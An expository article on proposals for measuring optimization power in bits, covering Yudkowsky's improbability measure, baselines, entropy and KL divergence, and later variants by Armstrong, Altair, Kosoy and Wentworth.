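# Measuring Optimization Power in Bits: The Proposals and Their Limits

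## Optimization processes and the information theory needed to measure them

An optimization process is anything, with or without a mind, that reliably moves a system toward states that rank higher in some ordering. Examples include people, natural selection and the algorithms that train AI systems. A small literature, much of it on the forum LessWrong, has tried to measure how strongly such a process pushes, usually in bits, the unit of information theory. The definition above is deliberately loose, and the research group Dovetail acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

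In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses the example of a person building a Toyota Corolla, which has on the order of 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car of any kind. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always stop it from working. The builder still produces one of the few arrangements that work, though seldom alone. When a reader objected that a car's quality owes a great deal to the society around its builder, Yudkowsky agreed and gave this as a reason to speak of "optimization processes" and not just of optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant, for example, takes an economy and a history of science.

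Natural selection has no explicitly represented goal. Organisms vary by chance, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common, so the relevant ordering is reproductive success. Shaking a box of atoms would practically never produce a rabbit, but selection produced one over billions of years because useful chance variations accumulated.

A training algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network, the numbers that determine its behavior. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are, and the ordering here is that less loss is better. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss and makes that change. Altair (2023) remarks in the draft *Introduction to optimization* that someone watching a computer do this kind of thing could tell that it was not guessing at random. In Altair's simplest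 example, space probes land all over a cratered planet and roll to the bottoms of the craters.

### Why anyone would want a number

One use of measuring optimization is to detect optimizers. If explorers found alien machinery in space with cables made of flexible high-temperature superconductors, they could infer that something had optimized the cables without knowing what the electricity was for. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, makes the inference quantitative: the less probable so good an outcome would be without optimization, the stronger the evidence that an optimizer produced it. A commenter on that essay corrected this by pointing out that the evidence also depends on how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer in the area would hit a target at least as small as one in 10<sup>30</sup>, then an outcome of only one-in-a-thousand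 quality would be evidence against an optimizer.

A measure of optimization power can also be used to compare optimizers. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, arguing that engineers get their results with far less time and material. Such a comparison requires some common measure of the results.

Measuring optimization can also help with forecasting. If we know what a process favors and how strong it is, we can sometimes predict the outcome even when we can't predict the steps leading to it. A spectator at one of the chess computer Deep Blue's games could predict that it would win much more easily than they could predict its moves or the final position. Dovetail is interested in the subject for this reason, since it holds that the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. Yudkowsky did not expect exact figures outside small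 formal problems, and offered the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

### Orderings, utilities and baselines

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. It must rank every pair of outcomes, though ties are allowed, and it must be transitive: if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, then *a* is better than *c*. Transitivity can fail in nature. Gene variant A may displace B, B may displace C, and C may displace A, and Yudkowsky declines to call a population optimizing while it goes through such a cycle. The word "preference" is only a convention. For the probes in the crater, lower positions rank as better, but Altair warns against inferring from an ordering that some agent has it in mind.

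An ordering of outcomes is not enough to decide between options that involve risk. If someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to none, that ordering doesn't determine whether they should choose vanilla for certain or a coin flip between chocolate and nothing. A utility function resolves the choice by assigning each outcome a number that also reflects how much better it is than the others. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities.

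Arbital's *Utility function* assigns utilities of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. A coin flip between chocolate and no ice cream has an expected utility of 4, so the agent prefers vanilla. A 70% chance of chocolate has an expected utility of 5.6, so the agent prefers that gamble to vanilla. Doubling every utility and adding 5 gives 5, 15 and 21. The coin flip, vanilla and the 70% gamble then come to 13, 15 and 16.2, so the agent makes the same choices. Chocolate's utility was 1.6 times vanilla's and is now 1.4 times, so that ratio has no meaning. The ratio of differences is meaningful because it stays the same on both scales, where the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

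The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that ratios of the utilities themselves would be meaningful only if there were a non-arbitrary reason to assign some option a utility of zero. A measure of optimization is therefore suspect, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains, if its value changes when someone rescales the utilities or adds the same constant to all of them.

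The last ingredient is the baseline distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimization process were absent or inactive. For an agent, that might mean what would happen if it did nothing or took some default action. For the Corolla, the baseline could be a random arrangement of atoms or of finished car parts, and a working car is far less improbable under the second. Altair's example is a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. An observer who knows nothing about the rocket might spread probability evenly over all the space between the planets. An observer who knows how much fuel it carries would spread probability only over the places it could reach, and would find its arrival less surprising. Every figure in bits depends on the baseline, and writers on the subject disagree about how to choose it.

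### Bits

Suppose a lock has three dials with eight letters each, and a single combination opens it. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations, so a random setting opens the lock with probability 1/512. Each bit stands for one halving of probability. It takes nine halvings to get from 1 down to 1/512, so opening the lock by luck is a nine-bit event. In general an event with probability $p$ has

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits,}$$

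which is the same thing as $-\log_2 p$. If the lock is worn and opens on any of four combinations, the chance rises to 1/128 and the figure falls to seven bits. Twenty bits is about one in a million.

We use the logarithm because probabilities of independent events multiply, while we would like achievements to add up. Getting one dial right by luck has probability 1/8, or three bits. Getting all three right has probability 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 bits. Similarly, in an example from *Thinking Quantum* (2018), someone who learns three bits from one measurement and four from another, independent one should have learned seven in total. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, made the argument in engineering terms by noting that adding one relay to a bank doubles the number of states the bank can be in and adds 1 to the base-2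 logarithm of that number.

Bits add only when the events are independent. If a thief knows that the owner set all three dials to the same letter, the first dial determines the other two. Only eight combinations remain, so identifying the right one takes three bits in total.

"Bit" also means a binary digit, a slot that contains a 0 or a 1, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, compare the slot to a one-liter bottle, which may hold only half a liter of water. A file with a million binary digits can contain far less than a million bits of information.

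### Entropy and KL divergence

The figure for the lock belongs to a single event. Entropy is the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome's bits weighted by its probability:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the outcomes carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits of information, and the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. Entropy is also the average number of binary digits that the best code uses per outcome. In Pinkard and Waller's example, the codewords 1, 01, 001 and 000 average exactly 1.75 digits, because the most common outcome gets the shortest codeword.

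An event can be improbable even when entropy is low. An event with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries ten bits of surprise if it happens, but the entropy of whether it will happen is only about 0.011 bits, because we can be nearly sure it won't. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch to either "saved" or "destroyed" lowers its entropy from one bit to zero.

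KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution $P$ departs from another distribution $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) gives an example with an endless deck of cards. You believe the four suits are equally common, so $Q$ gives each of them ¼. In fact someone has removed all the black cards, so $P$ gives ½ to each red suit and 0 to each black one. Each red suit contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, the black suits contribute nothing, and the divergence is 1 bit. (Chodrow uses natural logarithms and gets 0.69, which is the same quantity in another unit.) The divergence measures how fast surprise builds up as you draw cards. The chance that a full deck would give a hundred cards with this pattern of suits is roughly 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about 10<sup>−30</sup>.

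The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If you believed the deck was all red and it was really an ordinary one, the divergence would be infinite, because you had ruled out drawing a black card.

Let $Q$ be the baseline distribution of outcomes and $P$ the distribution when the optimization process is at work. Suppose the process always produces an outcome in a target set, without changing the relative odds of the outcomes within it. The ratio $P/Q$ is then $1/q$ for every outcome in the set, where $q$ is the baseline probability of the whole set, and the sum simplifies to $\log_2(1/q)$, the same formula as for the lock. For the doctored deck, the target "red" had baseline probability ½, so the divergence is one bit.

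### Mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy and divergence describe how outcomes are distributed. Mutual information describes how one variable depends on another. It is the number of bits that knowing $Y$ tells you about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once you know $Y$. The sum in the middle is also a KL divergence, between the actual joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

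Pinkard and Waller illustrate mutual information with an object drawn from an urn and seen only in a black-and-white photograph, so the viewer sees its shape and has to guess its color. If there are four equally likely colors, the viewer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the color. If each shape comes in only one color, the shape identifies the color and the mutual information is 2 bits. If each shape comes in two equally likely colors, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If every shape comes equally often in all four colors, the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the color would reduce uncertainty about the shape by the same amount. It also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so with eight equally likely colors and only four shapes, the photograph could not identify the color every time.

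A channel is any rule that takes an input and fixes the probabilities of the outputs. A telephone line is one. So is the physics that links a robot's motor commands to where the robot ends up. How much information gets through depends partly on how the sender uses the channel, and channel capacity is the most that any way of using it could achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The textbook noisy channel carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability $p$. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives its capacity as $1 - H(p)$ bits per use, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with two outcomes of probability $p$ and $1-p$. If the channel flips 11% of the digits, $H(p)$ is about 0.50, so the capacity is about half a bit per use. At 50%, the output is independent of the input and the capacity is zero. At 100%, the capacity is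 a full bit, because a receiver who knows that every digit arrives flipped can flip it back.

A channel's capacity is the most information a sender could get across it, whatever the sender actually sends. If someone sends only zeros down a noiseless binary line, the mutual information between input and output is zero, but the capacity is still 1 bit per use. A channel can also lose information without noise. If two of a panel's four buttons turn a lamp on and the other two turn it off, the choice of button can contain up to 2 bits, but the capacity from button to lamp is 1 bit.

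### Four meanings of "bits of optimization"

Writers have used "bits of optimization", or comparable measures, for four different quantities. The first, Yudkowsky's definition, is improbability, measured as minus log₂ of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached. The second is how far the process raises utility above the baseline expectation. The third is how much the process reduces the entropy of the outcome. The fourth is empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations or states.

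## Measuring by improbability: how rarely chance does as well

Yudkowsky set out the improbability measure in two essays in September and October 2008. It requires a ranking of the outcomes and a way to measure the size of any set of them. If there are finitely many outcomes, the size of a set can be the number of outcomes in it. The target is the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, and its size is divided by the total number of outcomes to give its share of the whole space. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses the logarithm because these shares are usually tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

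Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applies the definition to a world with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, where higher-numbered states are better.

| State reached | States at least as good | Share of the space | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

Armstrong gives the states utilities from 0 to 7, but only their order affects the result, so rescaling the utilities doesn't change it. If X7 were worth a million, reaching it would still score 3 bits. States tied with the one reached count toward the target, so if the system were indifferent between the six lowest states, it would score zero for reaching any of them.

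### From counting to a baseline

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely, and it fails when there are infinitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with the baseline distribution, $P$. The power of reaching outcome $x$ is then

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

Under this measure, two bits means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well. If all outcomes are equally likely, the formula gives the same figures as counting. Suppose instead that Armstrong's world tends to decay, so that X6 and X7 each have a baseline probability of 1/32. Reaching X6 then counts as 4 bits, and reaching X7 counts as 5. If X7 would have happened half the time anyway, reaching it counts as 1 bit.

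An action usually leads to several possible outcomes. Its expected power is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities $p_a(x)$ that the action $a$ gives them:

$$OP(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\, OP(x).$$

If the eight states are equally likely at baseline, an action that leads to X6 with probability ¾ and to X0 with probability ¼ has an expected power of ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5 bits.

A process that does nothing still scores above zero on average, because scores never fall below zero and chance sometimes lands on a good state. The average is about 1.09 bits in the eight-state world and about 1.44 if the outcomes form a continuum. A process that always steers to the worst state scores zero, which is lower than the average for doing nothing. A score of one or two bits from a single outcome is therefore hardly evidence of optimization, though this matters little for a 50-bit achievement.

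### Adding up separate achievements

Suppose a system works on two unrelated tasks. In one it reaches the best quarter of outcomes, which counts as 2 bits, and in the other the best eighth, which counts as 3. Chance would do as well at both with probability ¼ × ⅛ = 1/32, which is 5 bits, the sum of the two. This additivity is one of the main attractions of the measure, because someone can study part of the world without working out everything else the system is doing.

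Armstrong adds the condition that the system's own preferences treat the two tasks as independent, which is stricter than it looks. Suppose there are two copies of the eight-state world, and the system reaches X6 in the first and X7 in the second. If it ranks pairs by the total of the two numbers, its total is 13. Three of the 64 possible pairs total 13 or more, so the joint achievement is worth log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, rather than the 5 bits given by adding the separate scores. That sum is exact if a pair counts as "at least as good" only when it matches or beats the result in both tasks. But this rule leaves some pairs unranked, such as X6-then-X7 and X7-then-X6, neither of which is at least as good as the other. Under any complete ranking that favors improvement in each task, the sum of the separate scores is an upper limit. The system reaches that limit, 6 bits in this example,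 if it gets the best possible result in both tasks.

Another difficulty is that the score grows with repetition. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a robot that solves an eight-state puzzle every time. Solving it once scores 3 bits and solving it twice scores 6, though the robot has not become any stronger. The commenter proposed calling the running total the "optimization pressure" the robot has exerted, and keeping "power" for the expected score of a single run.

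The expected score is also safer when performance varies, because one outcome is only a sample of what a process can do. In the same example, a second robot leaves the puzzle in its second-best state twice and solves it once, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. If this robot solves the puzzle 9,999 times in 10,000, its expected power is just under 3 bits, and the three trials happened to include two rare failures.

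### What the number means

Yudkowsky interprets the figure as how surprised someone would be by an outcome this good if they were sure that no optimizer was around. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found this odd, since a programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up is not surprised by the result, so the algorithm seems to stop being an optimizer once anyone understands it. Altair answered that the surprise is conditional. The programmer should ask how surprising the result would be if there were no algorithm, regardless of what they believe.

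The reader still objected that defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world would be a strange basis for atomic theory. Altair replied that a measure is different from a definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but "object" doesn't mean "a thing with length". Likewise, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the surprise measures how much of it has happened. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on knowing what would have happened without the optimizer.

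Yudkowsky also calls the figure negentropy (negative entropy) relative to a preference ordering. In simple cases, the score exactly equals a drop in entropy. Eight equally likely states have 3 bits of entropy. A process that confines the world to X6 and X7, with each equally likely, reduces this to 1 bit, and the 2-bit drop equals the score for X6. Total physical entropy can't fall, so forcing Yudkowsky's switch to "saved" moves at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world still becomes more ordered in the ways that matter to whoever set the switch. Yudkowsky adds that a creature that cared equally about every physical detail, including waste heat, could never optimize anything.

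The measure assumes that we know what the process prefers. Someone who flips a coin 30 times gets a sequence with a one-in-a-billion chance, and could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and achieved it with 30 bits of power. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that a description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is make the total description of events shorter. Here it doesn't, because stating the mind's supposed goal takes the same 30 bits as stating the flips. Saying that a two-headed coin wants to land heads also fails the test, since "it always lands heads" is just as short.

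Yudkowsky would use part of the evidence to infer an optimizer's preferences, part to infer its power, and the rest to check the resulting predictions. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Optimization* that, without a narrow prior over possible preferences, almost any behavior could count as optimizing something. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, so we can predict their later behavior from early observations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a similar idea into a formal measure, in which a variable in a causal model is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by assuming it optimizes that function.

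Even when we know the preferences, exact figures are rare outside toy worlds, because we can't list every better possibility, such as every possible car that is better than a Corolla. Random sampling helps only with weak optimizers. If a million random tries produce nothing as good as the observed result, we can say with about 95% confidence that the result is worth at least 18 bits, but we can't tell whether it is worth 30 bits or 3,000. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that the usual ways to judge an optimization method, such as the cost of a solution and the time needed to find it, don't require knowledge of the unexplored part of the search space.

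### Is an ordering enough?

The tail measure does not account for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect, arguing that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Altair disagrees, holding that a utility function belongs to agents and not to optimization in general.

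Altair's example has five states ranked A < B < C < D < E, with the system starting in C. One option gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. As with the ice cream, the ordering doesn't determine which is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options have an expected utility of 2.4. Raising E to 5 makes the second option better, and lowering it to 3.5 makes the first better. An agent that models its own uncertainty has to make choices like this, so it needs numerical utilities. In Altair's view, gradient descent and natural selection don't need them, because neither has to choose between gambles.

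One participant in the discussion thought that weights might make sense even for mindless processes. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, those frequencies could serve as something like utilities. The same participant noted that it is somewhat circular to derive a utility function from what a system typically does and then use that function to measure the system's power. Altair also works only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so the question of how often an outcome occurs doesn't arise.

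Altair's defense applies to the power of reaching a definite outcome but not to the expected power of an action, because averaging requires numbers, and the formula's numbers come from the baseline. With the five states equally likely at baseline, Altair's first option has an expected power of about 1.02 bits and the second about 1.39. The formula therefore ranks the second option higher, although the agent might prefer the first. Anyone who relies on the ordering alone should probably measure only definite outcomes, and the case for utility-based measures is strongest for mixtures of outcomes.

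### Luck and position

The measure is based on what a process achieved, which may be the result of luck. One of Armstrong's readers compared this to crediting a lottery winner with good judgment, even though buying the ticket was a bad bet. Armstrong replied that the early examples involve no chance, and that when chance is involved, the achievement to score is holding a ticket, which has a poor expected value, rather than winning.

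Averaging deals with most of this problem. Suppose a lottery has 2<sup>24</sup> equally likely numbers, about 16.8 million, and the baseline is a ticket chosen at random. The winner has reached a 24-bit outcome. But any particular number scores 24 bits only once in 16.8 million draws and nothing the rest of the time, so the expected power of choosing it is about 0.0000014 bits. In the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky excludes the winner in another way, by reserving the term "optimization process" for things that reach the same goal across many occasions and starting conditions. He also suggests scoring plans instead of outcomes, by the share of all possible plans with an expected utility at least as high. Buying a lottery ticket would do badly on that test. However, a plan's score depends on the observer's own probabilities, so an observer who knows less than the planner will underrate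 the plan. The observer could detect this if the planner kept getting better results than expected.

The advantage a system gets from its position is harder to average away, because it persists over time. Armstrong points out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search algorithm spread across the internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War. He doesn't regard this as a drawback, because the aim is to measure how powerful a system is in its actual situation, not how powerful it might be elsewhere.

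That answer is useful for predicting what a system will do to the world from its current position, but less useful for deciding whether to make the peasant king. For this reason, one of Armstrong's readers wanted the measure to describe potential power, so that we could call a system dangerous given a favorable environment. Another suggested scoring a process by its worst or average result over a set of starting states. This would separate the king's ability from the power of his position if the set included states in which he was a peasant, but someone would have to choose the set.

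The boundary between an optimizer and its position may also be unclear. A commenter on *Optimization* imagined two identical computers running identical software, locked underground on the Moon. One has enough energy within reach to build its way out and the other doesn't. If the energy is part of the surroundings, the same machine has two very different powers, but if it is part of the optimization process, the two processes differ even though the machines are the same. Another commenter would have judged both by their results, which is in effect what the tail measure does.

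### Power and intelligence

Yudkowsky did not intend optimization power to measure intelligence. When a reader complained that, on this view, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent, Yudkowsky answered that it would make him less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished without limbs, he must be very intelligent. A brilliant AI on a computer with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to has zero optimization power, because it steers nothing. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* used this case to argue that a definition of intelligence has to treat the ability to act separately.

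Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means achieving a lot with little time, computation or material. "Cross-domain" means doing so in many kinds of situations, including new ones. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue was powerful enough within chess to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But if the rules had allowed any means of winning, Kasparov could have knocked the machine off the table, which Deep Blue had no way to foresee or resist.

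*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, treats generality as a matter of degree. People can't learn to play chess as well as the best chess programs, so their abilities aren't universal, but they can learn far more kinds of things than Deep Blue could.

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* tested the distinction between optimization power and intelligence with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot now has far more optimization power than Einstein. This advantage doesn't come from strength or social rank, because Einstein could log in just as easily if he thought to type that password. Still, no one would call the idiot more intelligent. The "cross-domain" requirement doesn't exclude this case, since money is useful in almost every domain.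 The efficiency requirement does exclude it if we count the money, and perhaps the password, among the resources the idiot uses up. Whether the idiot counts as more intelligent therefore depends on what we count as a resource, and dividing by resources has its own problems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded, nonetheless adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as its working definition of intelligence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) presents the definition as imprecise but argues that imprecise definitions are useful early in a field, just as engineers made progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on what counted as one. MIRI also uses "optimization power" in a broader sense than Yudkowsky's formula, to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, following a definition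 of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In a footnote, MIRI suggests making this precise by averaging over some standard set of preferences and environments, with a penalty for resource use. Unlike the tail measure, which describes a single result, such a figure would describe an agent.

### Ranking policies instead of outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a variant that scores an agent's policy, the complete rule by which it chooses actions given everything it has done and observed. The baseline is a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely. Each policy $\pi$ has weight $2^{-K(\pi)}$, where $K(\pi)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that carries it out, so every additional bit halves the weight. If the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent is 1,000 bits long, then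 a random policy does as well with a probability of roughly $2^{-1000}$, and the tail measure is about 1,000 bits.

This still takes the agent's goal as given. Kosoy wanted to know whether behavior alone can show that an agent has a goal, and the obvious test, whether the policy is the best one for some goal and some set of beliefs, is useless. Every policy is best for the goal of doing exactly what that policy does. Kosoy therefore subtracts the cost of describing the goal and the beliefs. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and a prior $\zeta$ (the agent's beliefs about its environment) such that

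$$K(\pi') \ge g + K(U) + D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$$

for every policy $\pi'$ whose expected utility under $\zeta$ is at least as high as that of $\pi$. Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the utility function. The last term is the KL divergence between a standard prior $\zeta_0$, which favors simple environments, and the beliefs attributed to the agent, and it penalizes contrived beliefs. If the goal takes 200 bits to describe and the beliefs cost another 50, the agent in the example above has a goal-directed intelligence of 750 bits with respect to them. With the goal and the beliefs fixed, as Kosoy notes, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies.

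A contrived utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so the penalty leaves $g$ at about zero. An agent's $g$ can also never exceed the length of its own program, because its policy is one of those that do at least as well. A stone therefore has a low $g$, since its policy of doing nothing has a very short program. At the other extreme, $g$ is infinite if no computable policy could match the agent.

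Luck doesn't affect this score, because it uses expected utility rather than the result of a single run. But because program length limits the score, a short program that finds excellent moves by trying every possibility would score low, however well it played. Kosoy's other version of the measure also counts computing time and memory. It uses their logarithms, so a brute-force search through all strings of $n$ bits counts about as much as writing the right $n$ bits into the program.

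Kosoy's approach also leaves less room to choose a convenient baseline. Program lengths depend on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes $g$ by at most a fixed number of bits. That change may be negligible for a complex agent but could exceed a simple agent's whole score. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given task, so the exact value of $g$ is even harder to determine than the number of cars better than a Corolla.

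## Measuring by value: how much better the outcome is

A ranking of outcomes does not distinguish a small improvement from an enormous one. *How to measure optimisation power* imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and concludes that such an AI "is not one to fear". Several writers have therefore tried to define a measure, still in bits, that reflects how much utility rises. None has fully succeeded, and a short mathematical result explains much of the difficulty.

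### Where the ranking falls short

Armstrong argues that the tail measure cannot score mixed outcomes correctly. Suppose a system in the eight-state world has an even chance of ending in X4 or X7. These states score 1 bit and 3 bits on the tail measure, so the gamble averages 2 bits, the same as reaching X6 for certain. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the ranking of the states stays the same, so every score does too, but the gamble is now far better than a certain X6. If the utility of X6 also rises, to ten trillion minus one, X6 still scores 2 bits but is now far better than the gamble, so no fixed score for the gamble could be right in both cases.

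Armstrong also tried treating every mixture of the eight states as an outcome, with baseline probability spread evenly over the mixtures. Getting X7 for certain is then a single point among infinitely many, so its baseline probability is zero and its score is infinite. If averaging still worked, a gamble with a one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> chance of X7, and X0 otherwise, would score higher than getting X6 for certain, although nearly every other mixture is better than that gamble. Armstrong concluded that the tail measure has no averaging rule, and that its value depends on which outcomes, including mixtures, we list at the start.

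Average bits also mislead when there is no optimization. A random draw averages 1.09 bits, while a system that always reaches X4 scores only 1 bit, despite having a higher expected utility (4 versus 3.5). Subtracting 1.09 from every score would bring the random draw to zero, but the system that reaches X4 would then have a negative score even though it does better than chance on expected utility.

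The tail measure has a similar problem with definite outcomes. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), written before Altair came to favor orderings, compares two optimizers that reach the same utility, where the baseline chance of doing at least as well is also the same. The tail measure therefore gives both the same figure. But an optimizer seems less impressive if the better outcomes extend much further up the scale, because it missed far more, and more impressive if the worse outcomes extend much further down, because it avoided far more.

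### Putting utilities into the formula

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the tail measure's share of baseline probability with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Since utilities have no natural zero, it counts them upward from the worst outcome, $w$:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(w)]}.$$

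The utilities in the eight-state world add up to 28. X7 supplies 7 of these, or a quarter, so it scores 2 bits. X6 and X7 together supply 13, so X6 scores 1.11 bits. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change these figures. However, the formula fails on the three-outcome example that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the sum, so the top two supply all the utility, and the second-best scores zero bits whatever its utility.

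The formula is also sensitive to outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a ninth state with a utility of minus one million and a probability of zero. Every real state is now about a million units above the worst, so the differences in utility between them hardly matter. The scores become almost identical to those of the tail measure, and X7's score rises from 2 bits to 3. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says that adding such a state can make the score arbitrarily low, but the formula doesn't behave that way.

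Altair's 2012 proposal starts from the expected utility of the future, $E$, and how it changes over time. Altair wanted optimization power to be positive when $E$ is rising and negative when it is falling. Constant power should also produce exponential growth in $E$, because optimizers tend to improve themselves and get increasing returns. This led to

$$OP = \frac{dE/dt}{|E|}.$$

As long as $E$ is positive, adding up this quantity over time amounts to counting how many times $E$ doubles. Going from the baseline's expected utility of 3.5 to a certain X7 is one doubling, which we could call one bit. But if we add 10 to every utility, the same change takes $E$ from 13.5 to 17, which is only about a third of a doubling. If we subtract 3.5 from every utility, $E$ starts at zero and the formula breaks down.

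Altair tried to defend a natural zero point by arguing that a process with no resources can't do anything, so having no resources might count as zero utility for any optimizer. Readers replied that this confuses the utility of the world as it is with the means of improving it later. Stubbing a toe seems to have negative utility because we compare it with not stubbing a toe, but that comparison doesn't set a zero for the whole scale. One reader also objected to the condition about exponential growth, arguing that utility could grow exponentially only because optimization power was increasing, so constant power should produce slower growth.

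In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth measures improvement by how many bits it saves in describing the world. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable outcomes, so if we design a code for an imaginary world where good outcomes are probable, improving the real world shortens its description. For instance, a code designed for a world that probably contains a house needs fewer bits to describe a finished house than a pile of lumber, so building the house saves bits.

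This works for any utility function. In base 2, we give each outcome the probability $q(x) = 2^{u(x)} / \sum_y 2^{u(y)}$, so that each extra unit of utility doubles it. If an action leads to outcomes with probabilities $p_a$, the average length of the description is

$$-\sum_x p_a(x)\log_2 q(x) = \log_2 \sum_y 2^{u(y)} - E_{p_a}[u].$$

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the same for every action, so the action with the shortest average description also has the highest expected utility. Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had thought of this before, and a reader confirmed that Friston's theory of "active inference" turns utilities into probabilities in the same way.

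In the eight-state world, describing X0 takes about 8 bits, and each step up the ranking takes one bit fewer, down to about 1 for X7. The baseline averages 4.5 bits and X6 takes 2, so reaching X6 with certainty saves 2.5 bits. But this is just the gain in expected utility, 6 minus 3.5. Doubling all the utilities would raise the saving to 5 bits without changing the agent's preferences. Wentworth points out this free scale factor, and his essay aimed to reinterpret utility maximization, not to produce a unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts the equivalence but concludes that it isn't a useful way to measure optimization in bits.

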